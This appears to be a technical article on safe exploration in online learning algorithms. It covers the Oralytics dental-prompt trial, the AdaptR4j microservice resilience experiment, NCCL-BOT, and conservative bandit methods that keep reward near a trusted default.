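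Whereas a fallback to the incumbent at MSN or in Google's buildings would have stopped the exploration, the fallback at Oralytics was a coin toss, which explored more than the algorithm did. The coin toss was good for the data, since it gives the most precise comparison of two actions. It was less obviously good for the participants, because the app sent prompts at only 34 percent of decisions overall, so a coin toss meant about 50 percent more prompts. A team worried about tiring participants might have chosen a prompt probability of 0.3.

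Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, explain how the team graded incidents. A *red* incident, such as sending far too many prompts or failing to save records, harms participants' experience or the usefulness of the data and needs immediate repair. A *yellow* one stops the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, but is less urgent because a fallback takes over. A *green* one only needs careful documentation so that analysts can account for it later.

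The main trial paper lists the failures that set off a fallback. It misprints some 2023 dates as 2024, and the table gives the correct years.

| Date | Failure | Participants affected | Fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 30, 2023 | Could not read the database | 1 | Coin toss |
| November 16–17 | Learning service went down | 23 | Last schedule |
| November 17 | Could not read the database | 1 | Coin toss |
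| November 25–30 | App data missing | 1 | Record left out of learning |
| December 15–16 | App data missing | 1 | Record left out of learning |
| January 24–25, 2024 | Learning service went down | 24 | Last schedule |
| February 21 | Could not read the database | 5 | Coin toss |

Together these come to 109 of about 5,500 participant-days, or 2 percent. Most of the affected decisions should still be usable, because the system drew them with known probabilities. An analyst only needs to know which schedule was on the phone. The backup schedule was the most valuable of the three precautions because it covered 94 of the 109 days.

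These fallbacks didn't catch the more damaging problems. Early in the trial, staff noticed on a dashboard that very few participants had prompts scheduled. The algorithm had worked correctly, but the central server had stopped waiting before all the schedules arrived and had sent blank ones to some phones. Engineers fixed this on the next business day and recorded which decisions it had affected. Analysts need those records because using the logged probabilities for the blank days would cause the same kind of error that the editors' overrides could cause at MSN.

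The team graded the incident green, apparently because the algorithm wasn't at fault. For participants, though, getting no prompts is the kind of failure the red grade was meant for. It would make more sense to grade incidents by their effect on participants, whichever component caused them.

An engineering error also ruined the records of seven participants, about 9 percent of the data, so Trella and colleagues left them out of their analysis. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same trial, excluded ten people because synchronization problems had caused messages to arrive outside their 70 days in the trial.

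These losses should temper the reassuring summary in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which reports that neither Oralytics nor MiWaves ever detected an unreasonable number of prompts or a probability outside the limits. Oralytics staff made those checks by hand because the team had run short of time. MiWaves automated them, but on its first day a mismatch in the list of active participants caused the system to give one person the decision meant for another.

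### What the trial has found so far

The main question in the trial's registration, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, is whether sending a prompt improves brushing compared with not sending one. Trella and colleagues left that analysis for a later paper, and no result seems to have appeared yet.

The Oralytics team did publish evidence about whether the algorithm learned anything. They picked 16 situations and simulated the trial 500 times for each, assuming prompts had no effect in that situation. If the algorithm's estimate of the prompts' effect moved much further from zero in the real trial than in the simulations, the algorithm had probably learned something real.

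The algorithm had learned that prompts help in the evening when the participant had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. It had also learned that prompts don't help in the morning when the participant had already been brushing for about 100 seconds, had received more prompts and had opened the app the day before. The second finding reversed the starting estimate, which was based on nine people in a pilot. By the formula above, the algorithm began the trial sending prompts in that situation with a probability of about 0.68.

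In a third situation, the estimate seemed to rise steadily during the trial, but the simulations produced the same pattern by chance. Without the simulations, the team could easily have reported it as a success. Even the two positive findings are somewhat tentative, because one or two of 16 situations may stand out by luck.

The simulations also suggest that sharing one model among all participants was reasonable but made little difference. Simulated participants averaged 69.7 seconds of brushing with the shared model and 69.4 with a separate model for each person.

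Gullapalli and colleagues found a bigger problem. The app timed its prompts by the brushing times that participants had reported at the start, and those times were often wrong. Among the 1,808 half-days with both a prompt and some brushing, the brushing came first in 48 percent. So at least a quarter of all the prompts in the trial arrived too late to affect the brushing they were meant to improve. (The papers disagree on whether the app aimed for the reported time or an hour before it.)

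The algorithm couldn't correct this because the time of the prompt wasn't among the actions it could choose, just as Duolingo's algorithm couldn't learn to send nothing. Late prompts also weaken the comparison that the randomization was meant to provide, because they make the results of sending a prompt more like the results of not sending one. In a replay of the data that timed prompts by predicting each person's brushing time from their recent habits, the share that would have arrived in the three hours before brushing rose from 43 to 54 percent.

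### Randomizing care in order to learn

Trella and colleagues say they restrict the algorithm to protect participants and to keep the data useful. The limits do protect a participant whose response the shared model predicts wrongly. If prompts help her but the model predicts with near certainty that they don't, she still gets about 28 of them. But if the effects are of similar size, the limits reduce the benefit to each person whose response the model predicts correctly by as much as they increase it for each person whose response it predicts wrongly. They therefore improve brushing during the trial only when the model is wrong more often than it is right, so the main justification for them has to be what the researchers learn.

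The strongest objection comes from the investigators' own paper on monitoring, which says that an online algorithm "can only be validated once the trial has completed". Researchers can test a fixed rule before anyone is exposed to it, but the Oralytics policy changed every week. The paper acknowledges that such an algorithm could send so many prompts that people give up on the program, or so few that they lose the benefit. Monitoring can catch these extremes, but it would miss a policy that sends a normal number of prompts to the wrong people.

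The randomization still seems defensible. The prompts were added to participants' usual dental care, both options were acceptable, and a university ethics board approved the trial and its consent procedures. Nobody knew which option was better for a given person, and the loss in the earlier example can be calculated only by assuming the answer. With one participant's 140 decisions, the standard error at the randomization limits is about 13 seconds, so even at the end of the trial, her own data couldn't have shown that prompts were adding 10 seconds.

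This would not carry over to a treatment with serious side effects. The investigators say that in such a trial, the patient's condition should determine which actions the algorithm may take. A floor of 0.2 makes sense only for those actions.

The argument also depends on people learning what the trial found. More than two years after the last participant finished, the answer to its main question still doesn't seem to be public, although the data have already shaped a follow-up trial. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists the new trial as enrolling 230 people from January 2026 and due to finish in September 2027. According to MedPath, one group will get Oralytics coaching for 19 weeks while the other gets only standard instruction and feedback. The first trial gave everyone the app, so it could not show whether people brush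 better with Oralytics than without it.

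## A microservice experiment in which exploration did worse than the default

Oralytics chose between two actions that were both acceptable for patients. AdaptR4j, an experimental program that adjusts how software services handle errors, started with 30 actions, 16 of which let more than half of all requests fail in at least one test scenario. *When Online Adaptation of Resilience Policies Hurts* (Barot and Borkhatariya, 2026) reports that the first version of AdaptR4j scored worse than the default settings in three of four "winnable" scenarios, those where a better choice was available.

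Barot and Borkhatariya ran AdaptR4j on a laptop testbed with no real users. Their study is useful mainly because they explain in detail what went wrong. Similar learners do run in production. *OPPerTune* (2024) describes one that tunes the configuration of two enterprise applications in Microsoft Azure's clusters. In its experiments, the learner cut 95th-percentile response time by more than half compared with settings chosen by experts.

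### What the 30 settings control

Many large applications consist of *microservices*, small programs that call one another over a network. When one of them fails or slows down, the programs that call it have to decide what to do.

One option is to *retry*. Resilience4j, the Java library whose settings AdaptR4j controls, makes up to three attempts by default and waits half a second between them. If each attempt fails 40 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three fail for only 6.4 percent of requests. But retries add load to an already failing service, which here receives an average of 1.56 attempts per request.

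A *circuit breaker* instead stops calling the failing service for a while. According to the documentation for Resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker*, the breaker is normally "closed" and lets calls through while it tracks recent results. If at least half of them are failures, it "opens" and rejects every call immediately. After a wait, 60 seconds by default, it lets a few test calls through and either closes or opens again depending on the results. It can also open when too many calls are slow. A third mechanism, the *bulkhead*, limits how many calls can run at once.

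These mechanisms interact. If 60 percent of attempts fail, allowing three attempts per request should still let 78 percent of requests succeed. But a 60 percent failure rate is above the breaker's threshold, so the breaker opens and rejects almost all requests. AdaptR4j therefore chooses the retry, breaker and bulkhead settings together, and each of its 30 actions is one combination of them.

Once a minute, AdaptR4j reads the service's monitoring data as context and picks a setting. The reward for that minute comes from the same kind of data, such as response times and errors. The incumbent is a fixed production default with the same retry values as the library's defaults.

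The experiment uses LinUCB, the method from Thumbtack's second live test, rather than epsilon-greedy or softmax. LinUCB adds an uncertainty bonus to each setting's predicted reward and picks the setting with the highest total. So the default policy π0 is the learned policy, and all the exploration comes from the bonus. Because LinUCB doesn't choose at random, the log can't be used for inverse propensity scoring.

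### Why the learner kept returning to bad settings

The mechanism is easiest to see in UCB1, a simpler relative of LinUCB that ignores the context. It takes the action with the highest value of

average reward + α·√(2·ln N / n),

where N is the number of decisions so far, n is the number of times the learner has tried this action, and α sets the amount of exploration. An action whose average is Δ below the best one stays in contention until its bonus shrinks to about Δ, which takes roughly 2α²·ln N / Δ² tries.

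Suppose α is 1 and a bad setting's reward is 0.5 below the best. Over an eight-hour day of one-minute decisions, N is 480, and the learner would try that setting about 49 times. Sixteen such settings would take about 790 minutes, more than the whole day. LinUCB can also return to a setting it has already rejected, because its bonus depends on how familiar the context is, and a new kind of fault can make that setting's reward uncertain again.

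The bad settings performed badly mainly because their circuit breakers were too strict. Suppose a service slows to 300 milliseconds per response, which users would hardly notice, but the breaker counts anything above 200 milliseconds as slow. Every call now counts as slow, so the breaker opens. If it waits ten seconds and then allows three test calls, those count as slow too and it opens again. At ten requests a second, about 97 percent of requests fail, although the service could have answered all of them.

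Barot and Borkhatariya found that the naive version did worse than the default, but only under the reward it was trained on, which had no lower limit. When they scored it on the bounded reward they adopted later, it beat the default in all four winnable scenarios.

Suppose, for example, that the default earns 0.2 every minute, while the learner earns 0.6 in nine minutes out of ten and −10 in the tenth. The learner's average is −0.46, below the default's. If the reward can't go below −2, the learner's average is 0.34, above the default's. But if a minute of near-total failure really does outweigh many good minutes, the operator should prefer the default, and the bounded reward would wrongly make the learner look better.

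### Four safeguards

The second version of AdaptR4j has four changes:

1. The menu contains 14 settings instead of 30. No breaker on it may be stricter than the service's *latency objective*, the response time its operators have promised.
2. A setting that performs poorly has to rest for a while before the learner can try it again.
3. The reward is bounded, so a single terrible minute can't dominate what the learner believes about a setting.
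4. If three one-minute windows score below −1, the system rolls back to the best setting it has seen.

This menu is fixed before learning begins, whereas BCOOLER filtered its candidate actions at every decision. A fixed menu is simple to inspect, and it protects users from the start, before the system has learned anything.

The rest period alone could not have had the same effect. If each bad setting rests for 30 minutes after a bad minute, a learner with 16 bad settings to rotate through could still spend about half its time on them. With only two, it would spend about 6 percent.

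The rollback is the weakest of the four as a fallback to a known policy. It can't act until users have had three bad minutes, and it returns to the best setting seen rather than the incumbent. That setting may have been best only during a quiet period or under a different fault. An operator who wants a dependable fallback could return to the production default instead, since its behavior is at least familiar.

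With these changes, AdaptR4j earned more reward than the default in every winnable scenario. The clearest improvement for users came during error storms, when many calls to a service fail. With the safeguards, 9.4 percent of user requests failed during these storms, compared with 31.4 percent for the naive version and 32.5 percent for the default. The safeguards cut user-visible failures by a factor of up to 3.7 compared with the naive version.

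In two scenarios, however, the default let fewer requests fail than AdaptR4j did, so the claim that AdaptR4j "beats the default in every winnable scenario" does not guarantee fewer failed requests. Each result also comes from only three runs. Rewards varied little between runs (a standard deviation of at most 0.03), which indicates that the testbed is repeatable but doesn't show how well the result would carry over to another service.

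### Was it the safeguards or the learner?

Barot and Borkhatariya also ran UCB1 on the restricted menu and found its results statistically indistinguishable from LinUCB's. They conclude that the safeguards provided most of the benefit.

The comparison is good evidence that using the context added little here. If both learners' runs varied by 0.03, a difference in reward of more than about 0.07 would probably have shown up. The result also makes sense, because the context stays much the same during a single fault, so a learner that ignores it can still find the setting that works.

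Swapping the learner for UCB1 doesn't show that learning was unnecessary, since UCB1 also learns. Picking at random from the 14 settings would test that better. AdaptR4j did beat the best fixed setting when the fault changed over time, which suggests that adapting has some value when no single setting suits every period. The swap also doesn't separate the effect of the smaller menu of settings from those of the rest period, the bounded reward and the rollback. The smaller menu seems the most likely to have mattered, given how bad the excluded settings were, but that is a guess.

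A second experiment shows that the learning algorithm can matter a great deal even when its options are restricted. In *NCCL-BOT*, Shteingart, Sapio and colleagues (2026) studied the NVIDIA software that moves data between processors in a computing cluster. The software chooses among several methods for each transfer. By default, it uses a formula to predict how long each method will take and picks the fastest. This default is right about 80 percent of the time but occasionally chooses a much slower method.

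Their learner removes any method that, according to this formula, would take more than twice as long as the best one, and uses the predicted times as starting estimates for the rest. It also scales the reward, dividing the shortest predicted time by the actual transfer time. The team tuned the learner on clusters of 4 and 8 machines and tested it mostly on clusters of 16 and 32, by replaying recorded measurements. The table gives the extra time compared with always using the best method, over 100 decisions in each situation.

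| | Average extra time | 99th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incumbent formula | 6.1% | 103% |
| UCB1, starting from the formula's predictions | 1.6% | 9.9% |
| UCB1, starting from nothing | 4.8% | 63% |
| Trying each method once, then committing | 4.7% | 63% |

Both versions of UCB1 chose from the same filtered set of options, so the threefold difference in their averages comes from their starting estimates. Continuing to learn also mattered, since committing after one try did about as badly as starting without estimates. Part of the difference in the 99th percentile comes from one method being slow on first use, not from worse decisions.

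The filter barely changed the loss, which was 1.00 percent with it and 1.01 percent without it, by a measure that ignores first-use delays. It nearly halved the exploration and never removed the best method. The learner was already cautious, with α at 0.093. With that value, it would have dropped each bad setting in the eight-hour example above after one try. So a restricted menu helps most when the learner explores heavily or when a single try does real harm, and AdaptR4j's first version had both problems.

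Shteingart and colleagues also ran live tests but don't claim an overall gain from them. Measuring every transfer and keeping the machines synchronized took time, and small transfers were slower than with the existing software. In the replay, leaving small transfers to the existing software cut UCB1's average loss from 1.6 to 1.15 percent, because the existing formula made no mistakes on them.

### Who decides what is safe to try

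Barot and Borkhatariya saw which settings failed in their tests, wrote AdaptR4j's menu rule to exclude settings of that kind, and then measured the rule's benefit on the same test data. The rule sounds like ordinary engineering judgment and may well be a good one, but the reported gain is probably somewhat larger than it would give on new faults. A fair test would be to fix the rule first and then try it on faults that nobody had looked at.

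The rule can also exclude something useful. A strict breaker protects a struggling service from further calls, which may let it recover sooner. A reward that counts only the outcomes of the caller's own requests omits this benefit, and a study on one laptop may not reproduce it.

The first objection applies less to NCCL-BOT's filter because its rule came from an existing formula. But after seeing the test results, its designers also recommended dropping one method that can stall for six to eight seconds the first time it is used.

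Designers can sometimes try to prove that every action is safe. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* for a simulated drone that has to hover in place. Each action is a complete controller, and they show mathematically that each one keeps the drone's errors within a bounded region. The learner only chooses which controller to use at each moment, so exploration should affect how smoothly the drone flies but not whether it stays safe. Every policy they evaluated in the simulations stayed safe.

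The proof has a gap, though. It gives each controller its own safe region, so a drone inside the region for controller A may be outside the one for controller B when the learner switches. Control theorists know that switching between two stable controllers can make a system unstable. To close the gap, the proof would need a single region that is safe for every controller the learner can choose. The same caution applies to AdaptR4j on a smaller scale, because checking each setting separately doesn't show what happens when a program changes them every minute.

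### Excellent metrics while 94 percent of requests failed

An earlier version of the test software had produced very different results. About 94 percent of user requests were failing, yet response times and error rates looked excellent, and the average rewards it reported included 0.72 and 0.81.

Two faults combined to produce this. The first was a mismatch of units that made every circuit breaker 100 times too strict. Resilience4j reads the failure threshold as a percentage, so 50 means half of all calls. If a program supplies 0.5 to mean half, the breaker opens when 0.5 percent of calls fail. With the library's default window of 100 calls, a single failure is enough. Suppose a healthy service fails on 1 percent of calls and gets 20 requests a second. With the other settings at their defaults and no retries, the breaker would reject about 90 percent of requests.

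The second fault was that the metrics left out rejected calls. If 1,000 requests arrive, the breaker rejects 940, and 59 of the other 60 succeed, the measured error rate is 1 in 60, or 1.7 percent, while the true failure rate is 94.1 percent. The measured response times also look good, since they come only from the few calls that got through.

Counting the rejections would not have fixed the response times either, because a rejection takes almost no time. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from its book on running reliable services, warns that fast failures can make overall response times misleading and advises tracking successful and failed requests separately.

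The logging errors at MSN distorted estimates of how a policy would perform. Here the error hid the failure of the policy already running, so any fallback that relied on the same metrics would have been ineffective. AdaptR4j's rollback requires three windows with rewards below −1. With average rewards of 0.72 and 0.81, it would not have triggered, however long the failure lasted. If something else had triggered it, the system would have used the same faulty reward to choose the "best setting seen", which could easily have been the setting that rejected the most requests.

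This can happen in large live systems without any learning algorithm. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe an outage on October 29, 2025, in the Microsoft service that routes internet traffic to customers' applications. A faulty configuration spread through a staged rollout and passed every health check because the damage appeared only later, in a background process. By then the system had saved the faulty configuration as its "last known good" version, which it was supposed to restore in an emergency.

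Microsoft's repairs included making the background step run before the health check, leaving more time between stages, and letting engineers return to any earlier saved version instead of only the latest. The last repair would also help a learner like AdaptR4j, because an operator could keep the original production default as a saved version that the learner cannot overwrite, regardless of reward.

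The trigger also needs data from outside the component it monitors. Google recommends some *black-box monitoring*, which tests a service as a user would experience it. For AdaptR4j, a separate program could send ordinary requests and count how many get a correct answer. With 94 percent of requests failing, ten such requests would almost certainly have exposed the problem. An even simpler check is to compare the number of requests received with the number of outcomes recorded, which in the example above would be 1,000 and 60. Before launch, operators can make the service reject every request and see whether the fallback takes over.

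## Conservative bandits: guaranteeing a share of the default's reward

AdaptR4j paused a bad setting only after it had hurt users. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) propose checking a new action before trying it. Their learner may take the action only if the learner's total reward would stay high enough even on a pessimistic estimate of what the action earns. The paper offers proofs and simulations, and its main example is a fictional company, Zonlex, whose engineers have refined its website for years. The manager thinks another design might earn more but can't afford to lose more than 10 percent of revenue at any point, because operations depend on the cash.

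The default policy here is the trusted incumbent, which Wu and colleagues treat as a single action with mean reward μ0. Write a_s for the action taken at decision s and μ(a_s) for its mean reward. The condition is

Σ μ(a_s) ≥ (1 − α)·μ0·t, summing over s = 1 to t, for every t.

The operator chooses α, the share of the incumbent's reward that the system may give up. For Zonlex it is 0.1. The probability that the algorithm satisfies the condition at all times must be at least 1 − δ. Because the condition uses mean rewards, a good action that happens to get no clicks doesn't violate it. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the condition to the rewards the system actually receives, which is closer to what Zonlex's manager would see in the accounts.

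### The check before each exploratory action

The *budget* is the amount by which the left side of the condition exceeds the right. Each default action adds α·μ0 to it, and each action worth less than (1 − α)·μ0 reduces it. The algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats these steps:

1. Calculate a confidence interval for the mean reward of each new action.
2. Pick the action with the highest upper end as the candidate, as an ordinary UCB learner would.
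3. Calculate what the budget would be after taking the candidate, valuing every exploratory action so far, and the candidate itself, at the lower end of its interval.
4. Take the candidate if this figure is at least zero. Otherwise take the default action.

Suppose the default action earns 0.5 and α is 0.1. Each default action then adds 0.05 to the budget. We assume only that a new action's mean reward isn't negative, so it might earn nothing and use up 0.45. The learner therefore needs nine default actions for each exploratory one. It can first explore at decision 10, and after 100 default actions it can take 11 exploratory ones.

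The allowance grows once the new action has recorded results. In the next table, the new action has a mean reward of 0.6, and its observed average stays at 0.6 throughout. The intervals follow the simpler of two formulas in the paper, with δ at 5 percent, but are half as wide as the paper's because yes-or-no rewards vary less than its proofs allow for.

| Trials of the new action so far | Lower end of its interval | Default actions needed before the next trial | The same if the learner ignored the results |
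| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 167 | 189 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 239 | 459 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 283 | 909 |
| 200 | 0.38 | 271 | 1,809 |
| 500 | 0.45 | 0 | 4,509 |

The values in the third column eventually fall because raising the lower end increases the value of every past trial as well as the next one. After about 420 decisions, 290 of them default actions, this learner never has to return to the default.

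A bad new action takes longer to evaluate. If it earns 0.2, the learner needs 93 trials before the upper end of the action's confidence interval drops below the default's 0.5, and it must take 837 default actions to offset them. An ordinary UCB learner would make the same 93 trials in a row, earning 40 percent of the default's reward during them. Both learners lose about 28 units of reward in total, but the conservative one spreads the loss over 930 decisions and keeps its total reward near 94 percent of the default's.

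### Epsilon-greedy with the same target

Epsilon-greedy around a trusted incumbent is much simpler and comes close to this guarantee. If rewards can't be negative, its expected reward is at least (1 − ε0)·μ0, by the epsilon-greedy value formula. Setting ε0 equal to α therefore meets the target on average, without confidence intervals.

It doesn't meet the target at every moment, because exploratory draws can come early or in clusters. Suppose every alternative earns nothing and ε0 is 10 percent. A single exploratory draw in the first nine decisions puts the total below the floor, and the chance of at least one is 61 percent. If the system runs long enough, the total is certain to fall below the floor. If the alternatives earn 0.4, the chance of this ever happening is about 11 percent, and nearly all of that risk is in the first few decisions.

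An operator can fix most of this by first building up a reserve of reward. Suppose the site follows the incumbent for 100 decisions and then explores at 5 percent. Even if every alternative earns nothing, the chance that the total ever falls below 90 percent of the incumbent's is less than one in 500,000. An analyst can also reuse this version's log for inverse propensity scoring, which isn't possible with a log from Conservative UCB or LinUCB. Conservative UCB has the advantage of exploring more as the evidence improves and switching to a better action by itself, while epsilon-greedy stays with the incumbent until someone replaces it.

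The guarantee depends on π0 being the incumbent. If π0 is the learned policy, setting ε0 to 10 percent guarantees only 90 percent of what that policy earns, even if that is very little.

The argument also fails if an action can do serious harm. If random draws average −2, exploring at 10 percent lowers the expected reward to 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25. Conservative UCB can be adapted to such a case only if the operator knows how low an action's mean reward could be, because without a known limit no number of default actions is enough to offset a trial. If the worst possible mean reward is −10, the algorithm has to take 209 default actions before each trial of an unknown action.

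### What the guarantee adds to regret

With K new actions and n decisions, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of order

√(n·K·L) + K·L / (α·μ0),

where L grows roughly with the logarithm of n. The first term is the usual bound for UCB. The second is the price of the guarantee, and it doubles if the operator halves α.

Wu and colleagues compare this with a simpler plan that takes the default action until it has accumulated enough reward to cover any later loss, and only then starts to learn. That plan multiplies the main term by about 1/(α·μ0), which is 20 in the example. They also prove that an added loss of order K/(α·μ0) is unavoidable in the worst case, even for an algorithm that has to meet the target only at the end.

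In a more detailed version of the bound, the added loss is proportional to the gap between the default and the best action. If the default is already the best, the guarantee adds no loss, as in the example with the bad new action. When the new action earns 0.6, the 290 default actions lose 0.1 each, or 29 in total. The detailed bound allows for a loss of more than 1,800 over 10,000 decisions, though always choosing the default would lose only 1,000. The bound is useful for seeing how the added loss changes with α, but it would be a poor estimate of an operator's actual loss.

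In the paper's simulations, the incumbent earned 0.5, one alternative earned 0.6 and three earned 0.4. With α at 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB. A competing method that had to meet the target only at the end had lower regret, but it fell below the target early on.

### Extending the check to contexts

Zonlex's incumbent policy always takes the same action, but most real ones choose an action based on the visitor. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extend the method to policies whose action depends on the context. They assume that an action's mean reward is θ·φ, where φ lists the features of the visitor and the action, and θ is an unknown list of weights.

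Their algorithm keeps a set C of all the weights that fit the data so far. Before exploring, it checks that

min over θ in C of θ·(z + φ) + B ≥ (1 − α)·(the incumbent's total reward in the same contexts).

Here z is the sum of the features from earlier exploratory choices, φ is the candidate's features, and B is the reward from the default actions already taken. The check uses the single list of weights that minimizes the total predicted reward of all the exploratory choices. Good results with one group of visitors can therefore offset possible losses from exploring with another.

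Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the learner returns to the incumbent only a limited number of times, however long it runs, but the limit is tens of millions of returns even with four features and modest values for everything else. In simulations with 100 actions and the tenth-best as the incumbent, however, the algorithm followed the incumbent early on and then approached the performance of the unconstrained learner. It never fell below the reward floor, while the unconstrained learner was below it in a large share of the first 1,000 decisions.

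### Slow early learning

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, found that these algorithms follow the incumbent for much longer than the condition requires. They simulated a version of Conservative UCB that used the true mean rewards in its check, and its regret was almost the same as ordinary UCB's. Most of the delay therefore comes from loose estimates of the budget, and better estimates can reduce it.

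Their first change is to add up the rewards the learner has received and subtract one safety margin from the total, instead of assuming the worst about each action separately. The second is to look for another promising action when the favorite fails the safety check, and to fall back on the incumbent only if none passes. They tested both changes on 70 simulated problems with ten actions and α at 5 percent. On the problem where the full method helped least, the first change cut regret by 43 percent, the second by 12 percent, and the two together by 51 percent. In a simulation based on real joke ratings, the improved contextual algorithm had less than half the regret of the one by Kazerouni and colleagues.

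They also point out that a manager is more likely to check the results every few days than after every decision. If the condition has to hold only at checkpoints 1,000 decisions apart, the learner in the earlier example still gets 100 trials, but it can take them all at the start because the 900 default actions that follow will bring the total back to 90 percent.

Returning to the incumbent may also stop the learner from collecting evidence just when it is most uncertain. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies systems that show people two items and learn from which one they prefer. Its floor counts only the better item of each pair, so the learner can show the incumbent's choice beside an uncertain one and keep learning. In one simulation, an unconstrained learner's total fell to 84 percent of the incumbent's and stayed below the floor for about 100 rounds. The constrained version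 never fell below 99 percent, but had 1.39 times the unconstrained learner's regret. Always showing the incumbent's choice led to 3.5 times the constrained version's regret.

The delay hardly matters for a busy site. At 1,000 requests a second, MSN would make the 930 decisions in the earlier example in under a second. The delay would be longer if rewards were rare. If the incumbent's click rate were 5 percent and the new action's 6 percent, then with the same interval formula, the learner would need about 80,000 trials before it could do without default actions. It would need fewer with an interval suited to rare clicks, but a small site could still wait months.

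### Limits that hold in every round

A learner can meet a floor on total reward and still harm particular people. If it has built up a budget of 45 by the evening, it can give the next 100 visitors an action that earns nothing. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) makes this objection to limits on cumulative reward and instead sets a floor for each episode, a separate run of linked decisions.

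*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) applies the floor to every decision, so each action's mean reward must be at least (1 − α) times the incumbent's. The motivating example is clinical trials, where good results for earlier patients don't make up for a bad result for the next. But under this rule, a learner with unrelated actions could never try one that might earn nothing, no matter how long it had run the incumbent.

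*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) gives a solution for actions that can vary continuously, such as a dose. When the learner can't yet certify a better action, it takes the incumbent's action with a small amount of a random action mixed in. Suppose the incumbent earns 0.5 and a random action could earn anything from −1 to 1. With α at 0.1, the floor is 0.45, so the random action can make up at most 1/30 of the mix. The paper describes the gap between the incumbent's reward and the floor as an exploration budget for each round, which the learner can't save for later.

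Lists of recommendations allow something similar. In *Conservative Exploration using Interleaving* (2018), Katariya, Kveton and colleagues mix new items into the incumbent's list. If a list has ten equally valuable items and its value is their sum, replacing one with a worthless item still leaves each visitor 90 percent of the usual value. They note that a learner can avoid ever taking a bad action only when actions have a structure like this.

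An algorithm can also satisfy a limit in each round by randomizing. Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan (2025), in *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression*, consider a limit on expected cost, such as the risk of a side effect, for every patient in every round. Their algorithm can choose at random between an uncertain treatment and one whose risk is known. Suppose the limit is 5 percent, the known treatment has a risk of 2 percent, and the new one could have a risk as high as 100 percent. The algorithm can give the new treatment with a probability of about 3 percent. Once the data show that its risk is at most 10 percent, the probability can rise to 37.5 percent.

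The limit applies separately to each kind of patient, so low risk for one group can't offset high risk for another. But it applies to a patient's risk before the random draw, and a patient who then gets the new treatment may face a risk far above 5 percent. Epsilon-greedy around an incumbent already gives this kind of protection for rewards, since everyone's expected reward before the draw is at least (1 − ε0) times the incumbent's. Whether that is enough depends on whether people would accept the random draw, and many presumably would not if the treatment were dangerous.

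Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, set a limit on the cost that actually occurs. Their learner chooses a dose, and higher doses have less predictable effects. It picks only doses for which

g(a)·(m + κ·√(2·log(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where g(a) is the strength of dose a, m is a pessimistic estimate of the mean cost at full strength, κ measures how much costs vary, and τ is the limit. The second term in the brackets lowers the dose to allow for bad luck. In simulations, the cost exceeded the limit in 0.02 percent of rounds, compared with 13 to 24 percent for a method that limited only the expected cost. A real trial would still have to choose δ, and a value of 1 percent permits about 100 violations in 10,000 doses. The authors tested the method on synthetic data and battery measurements and left clinical data for later.

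They also tried a variant they call epsilon-greedy, which reverses the usual roles. With probability ε it gives a cautious starting dose that is safe without any data, and otherwise it follows the learner. At ε = 0.5, regret was similar and the method took less computation. The learner can still learn from the cautious dose, since any dose above zero reveals something about the patient's response.

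Das, Radji and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation*, set a floor on each user's reward in each round, relative to an incumbent policy. They bound the expected number of violations, so a few users may still fall below the floor while the algorithm learns. Their algorithm calculates the exact probability of every action, partly so that analysts can use inverse propensity scoring afterwards.

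In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), several agents take the same action. The floor in each round applies to their average expected reward, so one agent could do badly in every round if the others did well. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) combines a floor in every round with learning shared across related tasks, which should reduce the data each task needs.

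### When the incumbent's value is uncertain or changes

The basic algorithm requires μ0 as an input. Kazerouni and colleagues consider this reasonable because a company usually has years of data on its own policy. But an outdated value changes the guarantee. An operator who believes the incumbent earns 0.4 when it earns 0.5 will set a 90 percent floor at 0.36, which is only 72 percent of the true value.

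While the learner has no evidence about the new actions, it doesn't need to know μ0, because the condition reduces to having taken the default at least 90 percent of the time. μ0 matters only once the learner starts giving the new actions credit for good results. For this, Wu and colleagues give a version that estimates μ0 from the default actions and uses the upper end of the estimate's confidence interval. The regret bound keeps the same form, and in their simulations the two versions differed little.

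Changing conditions are a more serious problem. Suppose a new action earns 0.6 for 100,000 decisions and then drops to 0.1, while the incumbent still earns 0.5. The learner's average for the new action would stay above 0.5 for another 25,000 decisions, so the learner would keep choosing it and earn 10,000 units less reward than if it had switched back at once. The total reward would never come near the floor, because the earlier gains had built up a large budget.

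*Safety Aware Changepoint Detection for Piecewise i.i.d. Bandits* (Mukherjee, 2022) proposes a learner that restarts when it detects a change in the average rewards, like the one by Gerogiannis and colleagues. It also resets the budget to zero, so once it has detected the change, old gains can't offset new losses. Mukherjee resets the budget to simplify the proofs and suggests carrying it over in practice, but that would bring the problem back in the example above. The method by Das and colleagues wouldn't help here either, because it allows the contexts to drift but assumes that each action's mean reward stays the same.

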